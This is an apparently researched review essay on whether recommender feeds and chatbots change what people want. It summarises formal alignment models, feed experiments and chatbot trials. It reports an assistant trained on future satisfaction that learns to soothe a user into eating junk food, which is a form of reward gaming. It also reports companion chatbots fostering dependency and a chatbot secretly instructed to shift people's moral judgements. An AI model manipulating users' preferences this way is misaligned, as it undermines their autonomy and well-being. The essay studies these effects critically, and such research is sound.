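A person's earlier preferences don't always show whether a change in their wants harmed them. Carroll and colleagues describe Bob, whom a recommender turned into a conspiracy theorist. His case is disturbing because he would have objected beforehand. They also describe Charlie, who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts talking to a therapy chatbot. If Charlie's preferences at that time were the standard, the chatbot would encourage those patterns, and a therapist who talked him out of them would count as having harmed him.

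Judging by later preferences avoids this problem but creates a worse one, because the more completely an influence changes what someone wants, the more likely it is to be judged harmless. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food and is truly satisfied, so by her later preferences nothing has gone wrong.

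Reflective endorsement works better in Alice's case, because she might enjoy her meals and still wish, once she knew what the assistant had done, that she had kept caring about her health. But people reflect with the values they have, and a system can change those too. Suppose a woman uses a companion app for a year and comes to prefer the chatbot's company to her friends'. The chatbot has also praised her independence so often that she now values needing nobody. When someone explains to her how the app works and what it earned from her, she sincerely says she is glad, but she is judging the app by a value it gave her. Frankfurt's willing addict raises the same difficulty. Frankfurt accepted the result, and later wrote that how a person came to identify with a desire is irrelevant to whether they act on it freely. Someone who finds that hard to accept could ask whether the woman would have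 approved by the values she held before she installed the app, but that returns to the test of earlier preferences, which failed in Charlie's case.

Whatever a person ends up wanting, the process that changed her wants was unfair if it bypassed or weakened her judgement, as manipulation does. By this standard, the companion app's influence was unfair if its praise worked by exploiting loneliness. The standard works poorly for small children, who have little judgement to bypass when their parents instil honesty through praise and habit. It also doesn't cover bad outcomes of a fair process, as when a chatbot's truthful answers about professional poker leave a student wanting a life that ruins him.

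Fair process is the best of the four tests for identifying a wrong, because a system can't pass it just by changing the person more thoroughly. But it is little help in judging how much damage the change did, which some version of the person has to assess.

### A model in which the AI can change the goal

Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model to show where this choice arises. It extends the Markov decision process, the standard model behind reinforcement learning. A Markov decision process has four parts, ⟨*S*, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩. *S* is the set of states the world can be in, and *A* is the set of actions open to the system. *T* gives the probability that an action in one state leads to another, and *R* is the reward function, which scores each step and never changes. The system looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over *H* steps.

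A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*_θ⟩, lets the scoring change. For the user of the hypothetical video app, whose taste moved from documentaries to outrage clips, its parts are as follows:

- *S* is still the set of states of the outside world. Nothing outside the user matters in this example, so there is only one.
- Θ is the set of mental states that affect how the person evaluates things, and θₜ is the one she is in at step *t*. The user has two, θ_old and θ_new.
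- *A* contains two actions, showing a documentary and showing a clip.
- *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, θₜ, *a*ₜ) is the probability of the next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the system's action *a*ₜ. A clip moves the user from θ_old to θ_new with probability 0.1, a documentary never does, and nothing moves her back.
- *R*_θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the score that a person in state θ gives to a step. If clicks stand in for value, θ_old gives documentaries 0.4 and clips 0.1, while θ_new gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

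Each version of the person can score every step, including steps that happened while she was in the other state. Over 100 rounds, the totals are:

| Taste that does the scoring | Documentaries only | Clips only |
|---|---|---|
| Old taste throughout | 40 | 10 |
| New taste throughout | 40 | 60 |
| Her taste at the time | 40 | 55 |

The switch to clips left her 30 points worse off by her old taste and 20 points better off by her new one. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best according to every version of the person that the system could bring about. One could treat her taste as part of the state of the world and go back to the ordinary model, but someone would still have to decide which taste to use when scoring each step.

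Clicks are a crude measure of value, and θ includes beliefs and moods as well as wants. It is this broad because current methods of learning from human feedback can't reliably separate the three. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief alone generally shouldn't count as a change in the reward function. A shift in θ is therefore not by itself evidence that someone wants something new.

### Eight notions of alignment

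Carroll and colleagues compare eight proposals for what the system should maximise. The third column below applies each one to the video app over 100 rounds, assuming the user's taste would have stayed the same without the app.

| Notion | What it maximises | What the app shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The score by her taste at each step | Mostly clips | Rewards changing her taste |
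| Final reward | The score by the taste she ends with | Clips | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The score by the taste she starts with | Documentaries | Can lock her in |
| Natural shifts reward | The score by the tastes she would have had without the system | Documentaries | Gives up on helping her improve on those tastes |
| Constrained real-time reward | The real-time score, using only policies that leave her taste to develop as it would have anyway | Documentaries | Often allows nothing but inaction |
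| Myopic reward | The score of the next step alone | Documentaries, unless she already prefers clips | Overlooks long-term costs |
| Privileged reward | The score by one taste that somebody has declared correct | Depends on the taste | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | No single score: it seeks a policy at least as good as inaction by every taste, which no other such policy improves on for one taste without loss to another | Depends on what inaction means | Often allows nothing but inaction |

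Final reward is even more permissive than real-time reward. Under final reward, showing only clips beats showing only documentaries from round 9, compared with round 23 under real-time reward, because a converted user later approves of the clips she disliked when she saw them.

The results of ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") depend on the baseline, even though it looks like the safest choice. If inaction means a default feed of documentaries, clips fail because they score lower under the old taste. If inaction means having no app, and that counts as zero, a feed of only clips passes because each clip scores 0.1 even under the old taste.

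Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policy under each notion in five toy examples. One, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man called Derek whose great ambition is to be a poet, though he will hate the life once he has it. Under initial reward, the best policy pushes Derek into poetry and keeps him there, unhappy, for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. A system can therefore have reason to change someone even when it ignores all their later preferences. The best policies under natural shifts reward and myopic reward also push him into poetry. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoided every result that Carroll and colleagues judged clearly undesirable, but mostly by recommending that the system do nothing.

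Carroll and colleagues' most important example for regulation involves Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them, even for times when she is too tired to agree. The scores are identical to those in Bob's case, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob. A formula based only on the scores can't distinguish the two cases, so the difference must lie in facts that the model leaves out, such as whether conspiracy theories are true or whether exercise does people good. Carroll and colleagues accept that those facts could in principle be added, but doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant ones for a system as open-ended as a social media feed.

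### The danger of freezing people

A cautious designer might respond by protecting people's existing preferences, as initial reward does, but this can trap people in those preferences. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, its best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he stops being one. Regular retraining may not help, since Bob will restate his current preferences each time.

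Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how a personal assistant could have this effect without trying to. The assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, built from past behaviour, and acting on that estimate draws the user back towards it. Meanwhile the user's circumstances change, and she gradually adjusts to them. When circumstances drift at a steady speed *v*, her values settle at a fixed distance behind:

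lag = (*v* / *w*) × (1 + α / λ)

Here *w* is how quickly she learns from her circumstances, α is how strongly the assistant pulls her towards its estimate, and λ is how quickly it updates that estimate. With no assistant, α is zero and the lag is *v*/*w*. Tomašev and colleagues' default settings put α and λ both at 0.1, so the assistant doubles the lag. Raising λ to 0.5 would cut the increase from 100 to 20 per cent.

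The user may not notice the harm. In the model, her trust in the assistant depends on how well it matches her, not on how well either of them matches the world. After a large, sudden change in circumstances, simulated users whose assistant pulled strongly on their preferences stayed badly adapted and kept using it. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Flattery would make it harder to escape.

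Tomašev and colleagues use no human data, and their model assumes that certain values best suit each set of circumstances. Under that assumption, if a society drifted towards cruelty, an assistant that slowed its users' adjustment would count as harming them. Tomašev and colleagues say they draw no such moral conclusion and note that resisting social change can be a duty. They also suggest weakening the assistant's influence whenever a user's values lag behind her circumstances. But the assistant would need to know which values her circumstances call for, and it would then be deciding what she ought to want.

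The philosophical case against freezing people's values doesn't depend on the simulation. Tomašev and colleagues cite L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences, most famously becoming a parent, change people in ways they can't appreciate beforehand. An adviser who holds someone to their present values may keep them from such experiences. They also cite Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that a rational choice should give weight to a person's past, present and expected future values. This is more reasonable than considering only the values a person holds at one moment, but someone has to set the weights. An AI system that influences who a person becomes also influences which future values are counted.

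### Constructive alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the view that AI systems can't avoid shaping preferences, and propose limits on how they do it. They divide preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. Their model improves on Carroll and colleagues' by tracking beliefs separately from preferences and by distinguishing what the AI does from how its designers set up the interaction. The second distinction makes it easier to say who is responsible for a change.

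Within this model, a system should try to improve the person's well-being subject to five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it should not set the layers of someone's preferences against each other beyond a set tolerance.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should not end up wishing that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: their preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
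- Epistemic integrity: the factual errors behind their preferences should not grow.
- Empowerment: the less certain the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that they leave most of the quantities undefined. They don't specify how to separate the layers, how to measure conflict or distance between preferences, how much change to tolerate, or what the baseline should be. They suggest that in education the right comparison might be a human tutor rather than no teaching. These gaps matter in practice. If a rule required that, on average, the chance of the video app's user clicking on an outrage clip never rise more than 20 percentage points above the baseline, the app could show her four clips, but the theory doesn't establish whether 20 is the right limit.

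Some of the definitions Kanwal and Tran do give have problems. They judge endorsement by the person's final state of mind, so the woman with the companion app would pass. Their formula for limiting the speed of change instead limits the size of the gap at any moment, so it would allow a sudden jump that stayed under the cap. Their formula for bounded influence compares average preferences, so a feed that was equally likely to push a moderate user far to the left or far to the right could score zero, because the two possibilities cancel out. Still, a case that passes one constraint can fail another. A companion app that had moved someone a long way from her baseline could fail on bounded influence even though she endorsed the result. Kanwal and Tran also concede that staying close to a no-intervention baseline is the wrong aim for someone who is already addicted.

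### What a regulator could ask

A regulator doesn't have to decide which version of a person has the final say. The standards sometimes agree, as when someone would have objected beforehand, regrets the change now, and changed because an app played on her loneliness. When they disagree, more specific questions can still separate the worrying cases from ordinary growing and learning. For the user who moved from documentaries to outrage clips, a regulator could ask:

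- Did she come to want something different, or did she only learn that the clips existed, believe something new, or watch what was on offer?
- What would she have wanted without the app, or with a different feed? The regulator should name the comparison before seeing the results, because the choice can reverse the verdict.
- Would the influence have worked if she had understood it? A user who learns that the app picks clips for their effect on people's tastes, and keeps watching, is in a different position from one who quits on finding out. If the user is a child, her understanding counts for less.
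- Does she approve of the change when someone other than the company asks her, after some time away from the app? Regret is stronger evidence than approval, because the app has had every opportunity to produce approval.
- Can she go back? If documentaries are still easy to find and she passes them over, she has more plausibly developed a new taste than if the feed stopped showing them and her interest returns as soon as they reappear.
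- Did the company gain from the change, and did it know? A gain doesn't prove harm, but a company that measured the shift in taste and kept the version of the feed that caused it can't call the change an accident.

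## Have recommendation feeds changed what people want?

Experiments on recommendation feeds show that the choice of algorithm changes what people see, what they click on and which accounts they follow. A few also show small changes in political opinion. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether feeds change what people want, because most researchers have asked about policies and parties.

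### The Facebook experiments of 2018 and 2020

People who deactivated Facebook around the 2018 US midterm elections became less politically polarised, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Deactivation during the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Donald Trump, though the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. Leaving Facebook removes friends' news, groups and advertisements along with the ranked feed, so neither result shows the effect of the ranking alone.

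During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta tested the ranking on its own by replacing the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones, which show the newest posts first. People saw noticeably different political content and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no effect on political attitudes or on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the opposing party. They took these measurements between two weeks and three months after the experiment began, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023).

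### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues pointed out that if an algorithm has a lasting effect on people when they first use it, switching it off years later, as in the 2020 design, may change nothing. They could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off on X, where users in 2023 could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one.

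The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people differ. A shift of 0.12 would move someone in the exact middle of the group past about 5 per cent of the others.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
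| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Share of followed accounts run by conservative activists | +0.18 | −0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on everything in the table except partisanship and polarisation, while switching it off had no statistically significant effect on any of them. The algorithm showed people about 20 per cent more conservative posts than the chronological feed, 3 per cent more liberal posts, and 58 per cent fewer posts from news organisations. The shift in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents.

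Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who were new to the algorithm started following conservative activists it had shown them. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use therefore still receives posts from accounts it introduced. This could also explain why the Facebook and Instagram experiment found no effect.

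This explanation relies on comparing two different kinds of user. People on the chronological feed had chosen to leave X's default feed, and they were older and better educated on average. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences, but they acknowledge that these users may also differ in unobserved ways, such as having a stronger desire for control. They also didn't switch anyone to the algorithmic feed and then back again, which would have directly tested whether its effects persist.

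Of these outcomes, policy priorities come closest to measuring what people want. Participants ranked policy areas, and those newly on the algorithmic feed were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Someone might rank crime higher because she now cares more about safety than about schools, or because her feed has convinced her that crime is rising. Only the first is a change in what she values, and the ranking doesn't distinguish the two. Following a new account is also ambiguous, since the user may not have known about it before.

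### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to change the order of posts in X's algorithmic feed without the company's cooperation. A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of them counted as hostile. The extension moved these posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another, and each group had its own control group. The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024, with feeds unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

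Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91 per cent and raised people's warmth towards the other party by 2.1 points on a 100-point scale. Adding hostile posts lowered warmth by 2.5 points. Both estimates are uncertain, and the true effect of the first change could plausibly be between about 0.2 and 4.1 points. Changes in anger and sadness also appeared in short surveys inside the feed, but not in a survey after the experiment ended.

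About three-quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so a feed can evidently influence feelings without users realising it. But these were feelings about other people, and someone can feel slightly warmer towards Republicans without wanting different policies or different posts. Time on the site and rates of liking and sharing didn't change measurably. Other experiments with alternative feeds have measured beliefs, including one described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*.

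### Choosing videos from a slanted menu

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with 8,883 Americans on a website the researchers built to resemble YouTube. In the first three, each person watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then repeatedly chose the next one from a menu of four. Balanced menus offered two videos from each side of the debate, while slanted menus offered three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. People watched for 23 minutes on average.

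The menus strongly affected what people watched. Compared with balanced menus, slanted menus lowered the share of liberal videos conservatives chose by 12 percentage points, about the difference that random clicking would produce. For liberals, slanted menus raised that share by 6 points. People also had some preference for their own side, choosing its videos 4 to 5 points more often than chance.

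Participants' opinions barely changed. The experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and in most comparisons Liu and colleagues found none. The exceptions were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among some moderates, both in the same study. In the fourth experiment, participants watched fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect on opinion than sequences that stayed at the same level of extremity.

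A comparison by Liu and colleagues comes close to testing whether watching a video makes people want more like it. They randomly assigned political moderates a liberal or a conservative opening video. When the menus of further videos were slanted, people who started with the conservative video chose far fewer liberal videos than those who started with the liberal one. When the menus were balanced, the opening video made no detectable difference to what people chose next. The difference under slanted menus therefore seems to reflect what was on offer rather than a new taste. This is a weak test, though, because one short video is little exposure and viewers were only somewhat better than chance at judging a video's politics from its thumbnail.

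### Clicks and stated wants

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter's algorithm showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, for each of 806 users, they collected the top ten posts in the algorithmic feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw all of these posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

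Overall, users rated the algorithm's posts slightly higher than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political posts. The algorithm's selection was also angrier and more hostile to the other side, and it made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithmic feed, so engagement was a poor guide to which political posts users said they wanted.

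This gap does not show that the algorithm changed what anyone wants. Milli and colleagues examined each person's feeds at one point in time, and impulsive clicks can produce such a gap without any change in taste. The gap is, if anything, evidence against a complete change in taste. If the feed had made users want angry political posts, they would have said they wanted them, and the gap would have closed.

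A feed could still partly change what someone wants by strengthening her craving for outrage without changing her considered view. She would then be like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who craves a drug but wishes he didn't. Evidence of this would be a gap between craving and considered view that widened more over time among users of one feed than among similar users randomly assigned to another.

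Stated wants are an imperfect guide too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by what users said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it removed posts from the other political side. The apparent gap between what a feed shows and what a person wants also depends partly on how well researchers draw out those wants. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 per cent of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, while 29 per cent preferred the baseline feed. When participants specified their wants through a structured manual method instead, 33 per cent preferred the new feed and 28 per cent the baseline.

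### Could the effects build up over years?

The most serious objection to these experiments is that they lasted weeks or minutes, while many of the participants had used social media for years. Suppose a feed shifts a taste by 0.01 standard deviations a week. If none of the shift fades, it reaches 0.07 after seven weeks and 0.52 after a year. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades each week, it reaches about 0.05 after seven weeks and levels off at 0.10. The margin of error in the X experiment was roughly ±0.09 for people who switched the algorithm on. After seven weeks, an experiment of that size couldn't reliably distinguish the two cases from each other or from no effect, even though the shift in the first case would be about five times as large after a year.

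Experiments on individuals can also miss changes that affect everyone. If writers learn that angry posts do well, they will write more of them, and users of both the algorithmic and the chronological feed will see them. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) gives a related reason to study whole platforms. It estimates that a chronological feed on X would make the political debate less segregated, although Gauthier and colleagues found no change in individual polarisation. The estimated change comes entirely from people spreading their attention more evenly over accounts they already engage with, so it is not evidence that the feed changes what people want.

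These are good reasons to run longer experiments, but they aren't evidence that a slow effect exists. We would expect the null result on Facebook and Instagram if the algorithm had permanently changed its users years earlier, but also if it had never changed them at all. The X experiment makes the first explanation more credible for opinions on that platform, since switching the algorithm on did have an effect there, but it doesn't make it more credible for desires.

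Short exposure alone also doesn't explain why studies find no effect. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable experiments in the journal PNAS and found a median exposure of 101 seconds, yet many had strong effects. They also describe a longer study of more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

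The longest experiment described here covered 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. Researchers used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings, which Stafford lists in *Another algorithm is possible*. One added relevant news from varied sources, and another replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Democrats and Republicans. On average, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points. Piccardi and colleagues found a change of similar size in warmth towards the other party after a week. The two studies used rankings too different for a close comparison, but six months of altered feeds didn't produce the large cumulative effect that the objection predicts.

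### Tastes outside politics

Changes in what people want are hard to detect in politics, because many people have firm political views and those views depend heavily on factual beliefs. A taste for a singer or a style of furniture depends less on such beliefs, and researchers can observe it in what someone plays or buys without recommendations. Kanwal and Tran assert that YouTube's recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan over a weekend. They don't test this claim or compare the listener with someone who received different recommendations, though many people will recognise the experience.

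Laboratory research makes it more plausible that recommendation feeds change what people want. After choosing between two things, people often come to value the one they chose more and the one they rejected less, especially when their original preference was weak or uncertain. A feed might therefore have more influence on a listener who is new to jazz than on a voter who has argued about gun control for 20 years. If so, the small effects in political experiments could understate how much feeds affect unformed tastes. However, the laboratory studies concern people's own choices and don't show that a feed has this effect.

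The experiments suggest that feeds change what people choose largely by changing what is available. X's algorithm also changed which political issues its new users prioritized, which may reflect a change in values, beliefs or both. None of the experiments isolates a lasting change in what people want, and most weren't designed to look for one.

A music service could test this more directly by recommending jazz to a random half of its new listeners for several months, then giving both halves the same neutral menu. If the first half still chose more jazz than the other half, that would be evidence that the recommendations had a lasting effect on listening. The service would still need to check whether those listeners had come to like jazz more or just knew the names of more jazz musicians.

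## Do conversations with chatbots change what people want?

Two randomised trials, each lasting a month, found that regular conversations with a chatbot can make people more inclined to turn to AI for company or to talk about personal problems. These trials come closer to measuring what people want than the experiments on feeds do, but both took their last measurements as the conversations ended, so they don't show how long the change lasts. Most other chatbot experiments measured moral judgements, hypothetical choices, policy opinions or small donations, all of which can change while what a person wants stays the same.

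### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. OpenAI collaborated on the trial and gave the researchers access to the conversations. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for several kinds of conversation, including "venting/talking about personal issues". They could tick more than one of four options: a chatbot, a person online, a person face to face and no preference. The table shows the answers about personal issues from the 981 people in the analysis.

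| Assigned topic | Would choose a chatbot, first day → last day | Would choose a human, first day → last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

People could choose both a human and a chatbot, so the rise in the share choosing a chatbot didn't automatically lower the share choosing a human. Some of the people who stopped choosing a human may have switched to "no preference", though.

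Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so there was no comparison group without it. News about AI during the month, or answering the same question twice, could have changed people's answers. But both should have affected the non-personal group too, and its answers hardly changed, so the comparison between topics is better evidence than the overall rise. After adjustment for starting answers, people with personal topics had about three times the odds of choosing a chatbot at the end as people with non-personal topics. They also moved away from humans significantly more. The open-ended group moved towards chatbots, but its move away from humans was not significantly larger than the non-personal group's.

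The open-ended group's result is the most relevant to ordinary use, because people usually choose their own topics. Only about 10 per cent of this group's conversations were mainly about emotional support, compared with 43 per cent in the personal group, yet the share choosing a chatbot rose almost as much as in the personal group. A modest amount of personal talk may be enough to raise that share, or people may have had better conversations because they could pick their own topics.

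The biggest weakness is that fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled reached the final analysis, mostly because the others missed surveys or daily tasks. People who keep up a daily chat for a month probably like chatbots more than people who give up. The groups also differed before the trial, when 31.6 per cent of the personal group would have chosen a chatbot, compared with 20.2 per cent of the non-personal group. If the groups were about equal in size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. Perhaps people who disliked confiding in software dropped out of the personal group. Adjusting for starting answers removes the initial gap, but not any difference in how ready people were to change their minds.

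Shi and colleagues also found that people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to choose a chatbot at the end, even after adjustment for their starting answers and assigned topic. This doesn't show that validation caused the change, because someone who shares more problems gives the chatbot more to validate. All of these results are based on stated choices, and the trial did not track whether anyone confided in a friend less often afterwards.

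### Five minutes with a stranger

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which 944 people completed the main role of discussing a recent emotional experience. These participants recalled the experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other, told them which it was, and gave them five minutes to talk by text. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human.

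The participants' original choices suggest that most of the gap between the two groups came from people who talked to a human and became keener on humans, not from people who talked to an AI and wanted to do so again. Among people assigned to a human, the share choosing an AI fell from about 62 per cent before the chat to 45.5 per cent after it. Among people assigned to an AI, about 68 per cent had originally asked for one, and that share moved by only about two points. The comparison is rough, because the question before the chat mentioned "another participant" and the later one "a human stranger". Still, it fits another result, that people found the stranger much less judgmental than they had expected.

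Participants who talked to an AI also revised their expectations, rating its emotional support about one point higher on a seven-point scale than they had predicted. A woman who wants to feel heard may learn from five minutes with a chatbot that it can make her feel that way. She then wants to talk to it again, but only as a means to something she already wanted. If she later decided that the chatbot's sympathy was worthless, the new want would probably disappear. The 28-day trial can't distinguish this kind of change from a deeper one, such as coming to value human company less.

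### Liking and wanting

People sometimes keep wanting something they no longer enjoy much, such as smoking or checking their phones. Psychologists who study addiction distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but when wanting grows while liking fades, a person may be becoming dependent.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether "relationship-seeking" AI, which behaves as if it wanted a personal bond with the user, could make liking and wanting diverge. They ran two trials with 3,534 British adults in total, using a version of Meta's Llama model.

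Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to control how relationship-seeking the model's behaviour was. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that software adds to a model's internal calculations as it writes, to strengthen or weaken a chosen behaviour. At a setting of +1, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and showed a personal interest in the user. At −1, it was cold and formal. The study also used settings of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, making five versions in all. In tests with simulated users, a user's request to change style could easily undo a written instruction to be warm or cold, but had little effect on a steered model.

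In the longer trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues also randomly varied whether people discussed emotional matters or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most results. The next table compares the two relationship-seeking versions with the two cold ones.

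| Measure, on a scale from 0 to 100 | Difference for relationship-seeking versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

People found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones, by 11 points in the first session but only 4 by the twentieth. Much of that narrowing came from higher ratings of the cold versions, since ratings of the warm ones fell by only about 3 points. Meanwhile, people's sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased, and it increased faster with more relationship-seeking models. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between how much people like a chatbot and how much they want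 it.

Sadness is an indirect measure of wanting, though. Someone can be sad on the last day of a language course without wanting to enrol again. Most of the increase also came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model. The question about future companionship measures wanting more directly. Participants rated how likely they were to seek AI companionship, from "I will never do this" to "I will certainly do this", and Kirk and colleagues adjusted for their pre-trial answers. Discussing emotional matters instead of policy raised the score by 7.5 points, which fits Shi and colleagues' finding about personal topics.

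### How much warmth, and how often?

In Kirk and colleagues' trial, demand for AI companionship peaked at a warmth setting of about +0.5 and was lower at +1, where people seem to have found the model too warm. Liking and attachment followed a similar pattern.

The peak was also close to what companies were already selling. When Kirk and colleagues used another language model to score 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, the median 2025 model scored about +0.28. A small increase in warmth might therefore be enough to bring a product into the range with the largest effects, although newer models may differ from those in the sample.

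Repetition also seems to matter, as one short conversation may be too little to change what people want for long. In the second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session with one version of the model and answered questions roughly a month later. By then, the model's warmth made no detectable difference to how likely they were to seek AI companionship.

These results don't show that four weeks of conversations produce a lasting change. People in the longer trial answered the companionship question on the final day, shortly after talking to the model, whereas those in the single-session trial had been away from it for weeks. The effect in the longer trial might also have faded after a month's break. Kirk and colleagues also didn't assign people to the two trials at random, so other differences between the groups could have contributed.

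The trials included one measure of behaviour, which was whether participants chose to finish or to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model at the end. In the longer trial, 44 per cent said goodbye, and the odds of doing so were about twice as high as after a single session. But the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones, because people also tended to say goodbye to the coldest version. Politeness may explain some of this.

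Kirk and colleagues also sorted people by whether their ratings rose or fell over the month. For 45 per cent, liking and sadness at parting both increased. For 23 per cent, liking fell while sadness increased, which they describe as a signal of dependency. For every 23 people, about one more showed this pattern with a warm model than with a cold one. "Dependency" is a strong word for two trends over four weeks, because it suggests a loss of control that these ratings don't measure. But someone who enjoys a chatbot less each week and misses it more has reason to ask whether it is still worth using.

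The trial gives little support for the idea that a warm model would do her more good than a cold one. Kirk and colleagues measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and general wellbeing before and after the four weeks. The warm versions did no better than the cold ones on emotional or social health, and the estimate for emotional health was precise enough to rule out all but a very small difference. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm model, but this benefit shrank over the month.

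People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy. But they were no worse off than people who had only one session, while the policy group seemed better off. The gap may therefore come more from a benefit the emotional group missed than from direct harm caused by talking about feelings, though this relies on comparing the two trials.

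### Did moral judgements shift for two weeks?

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* is a much smaller study, with 53 young adults in Hong Kong. They rated eight scenarios, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). They then discussed four of the scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their ratings. It argued for leniency if they had rated a scenario above 5 and for a stricter view if they had rated it below 5. For the other four scenarios, they talked to a different chatbot about harmless subjects such as cats and dogs.

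Among the 47 people who returned, the average rating of the scenarios in the leniency group fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later. In the other direction, where only 26 people provided data, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. The average for the control scenarios stayed around 5.4. The researchers conclude that the chatbot changed people's moral values and that the effect grew over time.

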